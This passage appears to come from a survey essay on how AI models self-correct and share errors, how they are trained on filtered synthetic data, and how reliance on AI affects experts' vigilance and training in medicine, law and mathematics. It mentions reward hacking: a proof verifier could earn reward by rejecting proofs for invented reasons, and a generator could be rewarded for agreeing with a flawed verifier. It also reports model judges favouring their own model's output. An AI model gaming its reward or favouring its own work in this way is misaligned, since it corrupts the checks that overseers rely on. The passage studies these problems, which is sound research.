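Self-correction helped most on the puzzles, where a model can check a proposed solution against every stated condition. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly because nearly two thirds of its first answers were wrong, so it had many errors to correct.

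The strongest recent evidence for self-correction comes from a task close to an architect's work. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had 13 models choose among four designs for part of a system that runs language models for users. The researchers planted a flaw in a simulator that recommended one of the designs. Its recommendation was still right in half of the 58 problems and wrong in the other half. After choosing, each model had to review its choice and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered. Each model attempted every problem three times, making 174 choices.

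| Model | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 86 |

Twelve of the 13 models improved, but some of them used new information to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed code in only 4% of its first attempts, but had read it in 80% of conversations by the end of the review. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had always read it before making their first choice, so their gains are much closer to true self-correction. The request to look for limitations may still have given them a hint.

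GPT-6 Astra corrected two thirds of its errors and made less than 1% of its right answers wrong, which easily meets the standard. For the best models, the 2023 finding therefore no longer applies to every task. However, the conditions were favorable because the files contained everything needed to find the right answer. Even so, across all 13 models, about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the flaw chose the wrong design.

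### Medicine and law

Medicine and law seem to have no comparable test of answers before and after self-correction. The closest evidence from a specialized field comes from *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science benchmark. Across five models without extended reasoning, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better, lowering accuracy by 2.1%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, where the models had started with the most correct answers. *MatSciBench* concludes that checking a solution often takes nearly the same knowledge as solving the problem.

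That is probably also true of much medical and legal work. DeLucia and colleagues found that model judges often failed to detect missing information in answers to patients, and a model reviewing its own answer has no obvious advantage over those judges. But the models in both studies are weaker than today's best, so newer models may do better.

Testing this would take careful expert grading, because separate grades for the original and revised versions could differ even if the model had changed nothing. Experts could avoid much of this noise by comparing the two versions side by side.

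### Asking another copy

A developer could instead give the answer to a fresh copy of the same model to check. The copy might catch a slip, but it had the same training, so it is likely to miss an error that came from that training. Afrasyab also found that model judges tend to favor their own model's work.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the overlap on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. If n answers have errors with correlation r, averaging them is worth about as much as averaging this many independent answers:

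n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Two answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.05 independent answers, and thirty are worth only 1.1. Thirty answers from different models are worth 1.65. These models were small, but larger ones have the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

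The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a model from another developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between model families. The 2025 paper also found more similar errors among more accurate models, which suggests the problem may get worse as models improve.

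Shared errors also limit how much voting helps on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

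### A team of agents without an outside check

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, October 2026) tested a system in which models had to check one another's work on an open problem. The problem, about error-correcting codes, is how large a share of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Mathematicians know that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. The system ran three times, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 writing the proofs, and the runs took 187 hours and cost $5,694 in total. All three models had to approve a proof before it was accepted.

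The panel approved none of the 12 proofs it received. In ten cases, the Claude verifier had returned an error or a response that the program could not read, and the system counted each of these failures as a rejection. No proof could have passed, however good. The result looked like strict refereeing, and nothing alerted the researchers while the system was running.

The system also saved intermediate results, or lemmas, for later attempts. It took 24 of its 93 lemmas from reviews of rejected proofs. In one case, a reviewer corrected a proof's arithmetic, and the system stored the corrected value as if it were an established result about the problem. About 12% of the library's answers to the proof-writing agents cited at least one of these 24 lemmas, but Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this did any harm.

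In three cases, the Gemini verifier approved a proof that the GPT verifier rejected. Each was presented as a solution to the problem, so a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. At least one of those proofs was Gemini's own, because only two of the 12 proofs came from another model. The second model's disagreement was useful here, but the study can't show whether a second opinion from Gemini would have worked as well. No mathematician has ruled on the three proofs, so the only evidence that they are wrong is the GPT verifier's verdict.

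## Training on synthetic data

Self-correction changes one answer but not the model. To make the improvement last, a developer can collect the model's better answers and train the next model on them. Training data produced by a model instead of by people is called synthetic data.

Training on synthetic data is usually a cycle. A model writes problems, or takes them from an existing collection, and answers each one several times. A test program, a proof checker, another model or a person then filters the answers. The next model trains on the answers that remain, then writes new ones to be filtered.

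*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a cycle of this kind for tasks such as planning a trip. A model writes a task together with a program that checks solutions, then makes the task harder in steps. DeepSeek kept 4,417 of these tasks. The developers wanted tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. A program can confirm that a restaurant is in the right city and within the budget, but it doesn't check whether the traveler would enjoy the trip.

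### What the filter does

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 60 of them are right.

| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 20% of wrong answers | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 50% of wrong answers | 54 | 20 | 73% |

The last filter might be a model that shares many of the generator's misconceptions. Both filters accept the same share of right answers, so their results differ only because of the wrong answers they let through. In general, filtering multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by a/b, where a is the share of right answers the filter accepts and b is the share of wrong ones. Only the filter adds information about which answers are right, so an expert's judgment, or whatever replaces it, would enter there.

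Repeating the cycle helps only if the filter can catch the errors that remain. Suppose the next model exactly imitates the data that is 87% correct. If the better filter still accepts only 20% of wrong answers, a second round raises the share of correct answers to 97%. But if it accepted those eight wrong answers because of a systematic error, it will accept them again, and the share will stay at about 86%.

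### Model collapse

Without a filter, repeated training on synthetic data can also degrade a model. Rare cases disappear from its outputs first, and later the outputs become more and more alike. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

Rare cases can disappear from synthetic data by chance alone. If a disease appears in one of every 1,000 medical records, a synthetic set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no case at all, even if the model that generated them has learned the frequency perfectly. A model trained only on that set has no examples of the disease to learn from, and neither does any model trained on its output. Imperfect learning adds further errors.

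Shumailov and colleagues prove that variety shrinks to nothing in an idealized case where each model is a bell curve fitted to a fixed-size sample from the previous one. They also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then on its own output for several generations. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, was 34 after training on the real text and 20 to 28 points higher in later generations. When they mixed in 10% of the original text each time, performance declined only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data. They did not filter out bad output in either version.

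Researchers disagree about how much model collapse matters in practice. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict, and argues that popular accounts of the threat oversimplify complicated findings.

### Keeping the human data

One reply is that developers keep their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. The models got worse when each one's output replaced the previous data, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the output was added to all the earlier data.

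The mathematics is simplest for linear models. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, the new data is a smaller and smaller part of the whole, and generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches about 1.64, the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model. If the data set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

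Even with a limit on the error, accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on the real data alone, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). In an experiment with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation preserved major features but seemed to lose details such as glasses. A medical model trained this way could similarly lose rare diagnoses.

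### Filtering with an imperfect verifier

Keeping old data prevents a decline, but a model needs new information to improve. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond Model Collapse* that a filter can supply it. They trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices and had it produce 50 candidate answers per problem. The model often produced a right answer but failed to pick it out. At least one candidate was right for 60.4% of the problems, but the one the model ranked as most probable was right for only 19.2%.

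They also prove that an imperfect filter can be good enough. In their setting, training on the filtered data gives a perfect model as long as the generator's error rate is below

1 / (1 + b/a)

where a and b are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the filter accepts. For the better filter in the earlier example, the limit is 82%, and for the worse one it is 64%. Below the limit, most of the kept answers are right, and with enough data the errors are outvoted. Above it, the model learns the opposite of the truth.

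The theorem assumes unlimited data, a simple classifier that chooses between two answers, and a filter that decides on each example independently. Legal memos are far from meeting these conditions, since errors about one area of law may be correlated. The filter also has to suit the generator. In a test on news summaries, Llama 3 was a worse filter for Llama 2's output than Llama 2 itself, even though Llama 3 is the stronger model.

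*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the filter has a consistent bias. In the paper's linear model, the filter accepts an answer if it is close enough to the filter's own prediction. Training on the accepted answers helps at first because it removes random errors, but over many rounds the trained model converges to the filter's predictions. Unless those are exactly right, the gains level off and may reverse. A stricter filter only changes how quickly the model converges. By this result, a model trained on verdicts from a panel or a model judge would eventually inherit the panel's shared mistakes or the judge's.

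### DeepSeekMath-V2

The most developed attempt to drop human grading from the cycle comes from Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their system writes competition proofs in ordinary prose, so Lean cannot act as the filter. They built one in stages:

1. **Experts grade proofs.** The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts graded a random sample: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
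2. **A verifier learns the grades.** It reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.
3. **Experts grade the verifier's criticisms.** A verifier could earn the full reward by correctly failing a proof for an invented reason. Experts therefore graded whether its criticisms were real and justified its scores, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to do the same. The verifier's reward is then multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade.
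4. **A generator learns to write proofs.** It writes a proof followed by a critique and a grade of its own work, and the verifier scores both parts.
5. **Models take over the labeling.** As the generator improves, it writes proofs with subtler errors, and the verifier needs new labeled examples to keep up.

The generator's reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (quality of the self-critique)

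If the critique is otherwise perfect, the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's grade of its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Like First Proof's negative marks, this makes it worthwhile to admit failure. But "accuracy" here means agreement with the verifier, so a wrong proof that the verifier passes earns the full reward if the generator also labels it correct.

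At first, people labeled the new proofs with the help of several verifier reports. Shao and colleagues noticed that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and automated the labeling. The verifier examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every flaw it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof is labeled correct. All other proofs are discarded or sent to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. The researchers say that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no agreement rate.

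Checking a proof repeatedly works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is about 0.1%. But repetition doesn't help with a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects, and a proof with such a flaw enters the training data labeled as correct.

For the hardest problems, the finished system wrote 64 proofs, examined each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Mathematical experts graded these proofs for DeepSeek, outside the competitions.

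Human graders were still useful for checking automated grades. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that human graders gave the system 61.9 on a set of hard olympiad problems, while a DeepSeek model, averaging 64 gradings per proof, gave it 73.8, which was 11.9 points too high. A different scoring rule lowered the model's grade to 57.7, 4.2 points below the human one.

### Later systems and the official graders

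Several later systems reused the method or its output. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, without removing the wrong ones. They then used rubrics written by Gemini 3 Pro and a small model judge to supply the reward. This recipe used little new human grading, but the proofs came from a model that had needed expert grades. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which covers more advanced mathematics, returned to expert judgment, training a verifier with rewards based on agreement with expert verdicts. It accepted a proof only if the verifier accepted it on all eight readings.

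The best outside test comes from Nvidia. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one model on about 415,000 examples of writing, revising and checking proofs, all generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and another with rewards largely copied from DeepSeekMath-V2. Official graders at the 2026 olympiad gave the two models, together with the original they were built from, 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required.

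Moshkov and colleagues also measured the error rates of different acceptance rules on 300 proofs. The last column applies those rates to the earlier example, where 60% of the answers are right before filtering.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs accepted | Share of kept proofs that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model approves in all 8 readings | 31.6% | 77.2% | 79% |
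| Strictest single model approves in all 8 | 4.5% | 30.9% | 91% |
| Both trained models approve in all 16 (the rule used) | 1.1% | 18.7% | 96% |
| Both trained models approve in at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 69.1% | 80% |

The researchers used these rules to decide when to stop searching for a proof, but selecting training data involves the same trade-off. Getting the cleanest set means rejecting more than four fifths of the correct proofs. If the rejected proofs tend to be unusual, a model trained on the rest would also learn a narrower range of arguments.

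A jury of three models from other companies assigned the "right" and "wrong" labels, so the table can't reveal errors that the jury shared. The olympiad revealed some of them. Nvidia's verifiers and the outside jury both estimated a score of about 32, two points too high, because both gave too much credit on the same two problems. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". In their own tests, an explicit counterexample refuted an accepted proof that three models had given full marks in all 24 readings.

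The overestimate was small, and a system trained largely on machine-made labels earned a gold medal from independent experts. This is strong evidence that the method works for olympiad proofs, but weaker evidence that experts are no longer needed to check them. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues still described proof verification as relying primarily on expert inspection.

### Models that reward themselves

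Attempts to do without human grades began with easier tasks. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B answer general requests, score its own answers and train on the resulting preferences. After three rounds it outranked GPT-4 0613 and Claude 2 on AlpacaEval 2.0, but another language model judges the answers on that leaderboard, so the result doesn't show what a specialist would have thought of them. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that these early methods did poorly in mathematics and proposes having the model judge individual steps instead.

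*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) applied the idea to the judge, training Llama 3 70B on synthetic comparisons between answers, with no human preference labels. The model's score on RewardBench, a test of whether a judge picks the better answer, rose from 75.4 to 88.3 over five rounds. The same model trained on human labels reached 85.6. This is a success for synthetic data, although the judge got worse at easy chat questions. RewardBench covers general chat, safety and reasoning, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would judge a treatment plan.

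*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a version in which a model's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to its own answer. This reward measures confidence, which is useful only when confident answers tend to be right. In the eigenvalue experiment, choosing the most probable of 50 candidates was slightly less accurate than taking a single answer (19.2% versus 20.2%).

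### Medicine and law

Medical models trained on unfiltered synthetic data can fail to report serious abnormalities. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on real clinical records, then trained each new generation only on the previous generation's output. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from a sample of the radiology reports. In another experiment, the models were always given real chest X-rays but learned from synthetic reports. The share of reports that said "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13% to 40%.

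Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable, without knowing which model generation had written each one. They had to change 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and about 88% of the text from the last two generations. The physicians did not filter the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well expert filtering would have worked. Some of the other results are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, while in another the model reported a collapsed lung in 95% of images.

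He and colleagues also tested remedies. Producing more synthetic reports did not stop the decline, but mixing in real ones slowed it. With 25% real data, the vocabulary fell from 3,611 words in the first generation to 93 with an automatic quality filter and 43 without it. The filter selected reports by statistical features of the text, and no physician checked whether the ones it kept were correct.

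An experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues is a closer parallel to DeepSeekMath-V2. They trained a model on medical questions, using a model judge to supply the reward. The answers seemed to get worse, but only other models graded them.

Some parts of the DeepSeekMath-V2 method would probably transfer to law. Lawyers could grade a sample of memos, and a verifier could learn from them to find misquoted rulings, with a second model checking each finding against the case. The rule that a proof is correct if no flaw is confirmed would be harder to transfer. If the verifier can't detect that the memo on the engineer's employment ban is missing a statute, it will find nothing wrong, the memo will be labeled correct, and the next model will learn to write memos that omit the statute. A warning missing from a medical answer could go undetected in the same way.

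The starting grades would also be less reliable. Olympiad graders work from a common standard, but the physicians who graded visits in Nairobi agreed only slightly better than chance on which visits contained errors. A verifier trained on such grades would learn the graders' habits along with medical knowledge. Lawyers would have to supply new grades whenever the law changed.

Experts could still grade far less than they would without automation by auditing a random sample of the outputs that the system labeled correct. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, the true error rate among those outputs would probably be below 1%. The auditors would need to work without the verifier's report, because a lawyer who only confirms or rejects its criticisms will not find a missing statute that the verifier overlooked. They would also need a fresh sample after each round of training, since more and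 more of the remaining errors are ones the verifier cannot detect.

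## Whether experts stay able and available to judge

An audit works only if the auditor checks the work and knows enough to recognize a mistake. AI could undermine this in three ways. People who review its output may start approving it without checking, experienced professionals may lose skills they no longer practice, and newcomers may never get the entry-level work from which their predecessors learned. A reviewer's attention can lapse in an afternoon, but a shortage of newcomers would take years to show. Al-Dahle's warning is mostly about newcomers.

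### Approving AI advice without checking it

People tend to accept an automated system's recommendations even when they have evidence against them, which psychologists call automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

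| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these error rates may not apply in a clinic.

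Wrong advice from a language model can also worsen physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. A randomly chosen half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other half received advice without errors. The first group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 84.9%, a gap that was 14 points after adjustment. Only half of the first group's cases contained deliberate errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

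Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline without advice. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Treatment plans and legal memos are hard to verify by nature, so experts may be especially likely to defer to AI when judging them.

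Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a model made on its own. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions and could revise each answer after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

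So these physicians checked the sources, which was sensible because the assistant was right much more often when a source supported its answer. But a wrong answer with a plausible citation could pass. The published counts imply that the assistant alone was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time.

Other trials have found less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made their diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's wrong one in only 0.2% of readings. The rate was low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. It was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologists made their diagnosis worse by following it in 12 of those, or one in ten. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that doctors' notes looked much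 the same whether or not the doctors had received a chatbot's assessment, which suggests that they weren't simply copying it.

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in images of cluttered bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, and a model's error rate falls from 50% to 1%, the share of outputs with a missed error will fall from 3.5% to 0.3%, even though reviewers will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

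### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI erodes experts' skill comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. After that, doctors had the software on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months after its introduction with those from the three months before.

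*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes the results for 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterward, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations performed without the software. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

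Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and this makes the drop harder to explain away. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

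The researchers told The Hospitalist that a drop in detection rates in several centers and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". They also said the drop was larger in centers that started with higher rates, which is what one would expect if some of those high rates had been luck.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had such software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more across 5,013 examinations.

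| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped.

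*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, fits this explanation less well. Half of a hospital's endoscopy rooms had the software and half did not, and doctors worked in both. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve naturally over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. The researchers write in *Reply to Henry and East* that the studies differ too much for definite conclusions.

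The Polish result is a warning, but it doesn't establish that the doctors lost a skill, because they may have made less effort on days without the software. The researchers' own explanation, reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), is that clinicians become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI.

Skills may fade over a longer period. Lenharo also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

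Some doctors think lost skills may not matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Within 15 to 20 years, the technology had improved so much that surgeons rarely needed to open one. This is reassuring about skills that a technology replaces, but much less so about the skills needed to judge the technology, because without them nobody can tell whether it is working.

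### Learning with and without AI

Newcomers could fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomized experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior software engineers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for the others. Lenharo reports that the AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill they would need to review a model's code.

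Engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) found a similar pattern among 55 first-year students. Those with ChatGPT wrote better programs (89% versus 69%) but remembered less about them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In that study, 211 students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored higher on tests taken without it, both immediately and a week later.

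| Experiment | When the unaided test took place | Score after working with AI | Score after working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Right after the task | 50% | 67% |
| Bergh and Vassar | 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Contractor and Reyes | About a week later | 54% | 50% |

One likely reason for the difference is that most AI users in the third experiment treated it as a tutor. Only 9% mainly had it write for them, and their essays were no longer better a week later, when they had to write without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly found, in trials with 1,222 participants, that AI help lowered later unaided performance and that the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

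In law, a trial with about 100 students at the University of Minnesota compared those who used AI from the start with those who used it only for a final edit (Midwest Frontier AI describes the design). Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the early users did better later, even without AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a less encouraging experiment in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

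So AI can teach as well as prevent learning, and it seems to matter a great deal whether people ask for an explanation or the answer. But these experiments lasted days or weeks, and professional judgment takes years to develop. A junior employee with a deadline also has a stronger reason to ask for the answer than a volunteer whose task is to learn.

### Has hiring of new graduates halved?

Al-Dahle claims in VentureBeat that major technology companies have halved their hiring of new graduates since 2019. This matches a 2025 analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which used its own database of careers and reported that large technology companies were hiring over 50% fewer new graduates than in 2019 and 25% fewer than in 2023.

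Judging by these two numbers, AI probably did not cause most of the fall in hiring. If hiring is at half its 2019 level and three quarters of its 2023 level, it was already down by a third in 2023, so about two thirds of the fall had happened by then. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so higher interest rates and the layoffs that followed the pandemic hiring boom are more likely causes of that earlier decline.

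Payroll data are better evidence that AI has played some role. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole company, but a company short of money might still cut junior programmers before other junior staff.

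Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that US companies that adopted generative AI cut junior employment relative to companies that did not, mainly by hiring fewer people. But the companies that adopted it may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Critics point to data on the wider economy. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in 2025 that the mix of US occupations was not changing much faster than during earlier waves of technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. These results don't contradict the payroll study, because an average over all workers can hide a decline among the youngest. But they make it risky to generalize from young American programmers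 to lawyers or doctors. All of these data end in 2025, and models can now do much more junior work.

### How junior work trains lawyers

Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *The training crisis*, describe how the legal profession could lose the training that builds expert judgment. A first-year lawyer who reviews thousands of documents for a company takeover learns what normal clauses look like and where to find risks. Over about a decade, such work and criticism from a senior partner develop the judgment that clients pay for. A senior lawyer can learn to use AI well in months, but a junior lawyer can't develop that judgment as quickly by reviewing AI output. Roberts and Wilkins add that AI's errors become subtler as it improves, so reviewers will need more judgment just as the profession produces less of it.

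They see this as a free-rider problem, because law firms need trained lawyers but can hire them from a competitor. Suppose it costs a firm $200,000 to train a junior lawyer, whose judgment will then be worth $300,000 to whoever employs them. If half of the trainees leave, the firm can expect only $150,000 back. As long as clients also pay $100,000 for the trainee's document review, the firm comes out $50,000 ahead. Once AI does the review, the firm loses $50,000 on each trainee and stops training, even though the profession as a whole would still gain $100,000. (The figures are invented.)

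Roberts and Wilkins also present the case against their own argument. No one has shown that reading documents late at night is a good way to learn law, and simulated negotiations, planned mentoring and AI feedback might teach more in less time. They reply that people learn differently when a client's money or freedom is at stake. Pilots train extensively in simulators, but they still fly as co-pilots before they take command.

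### Reasons to become a mathematician

Mathematics depends less on paid junior work and more on people wanting to do it. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), postdoctoral researcher Arpan Sadhukhan argues that AI weakens an important motive, the chance to make a modest contribution of one's own. That chance existed because the strongest mathematicians never had time to pursue every interesting question, but AI could take up the questions they leave. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu describes friends in their early twenties who feel torn about continuing in mathematics.

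Experts may also become harder to identify. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, notes that hiring and prize committees have treated publication in a prestigious journal as a sign of ability. Sadhukhan imagines a high school student who uses AI to produce a paper worthy of a top journal while understanding almost none of it. Anyone choosing a panel of referees would have the same difficulty as a hiring committee.

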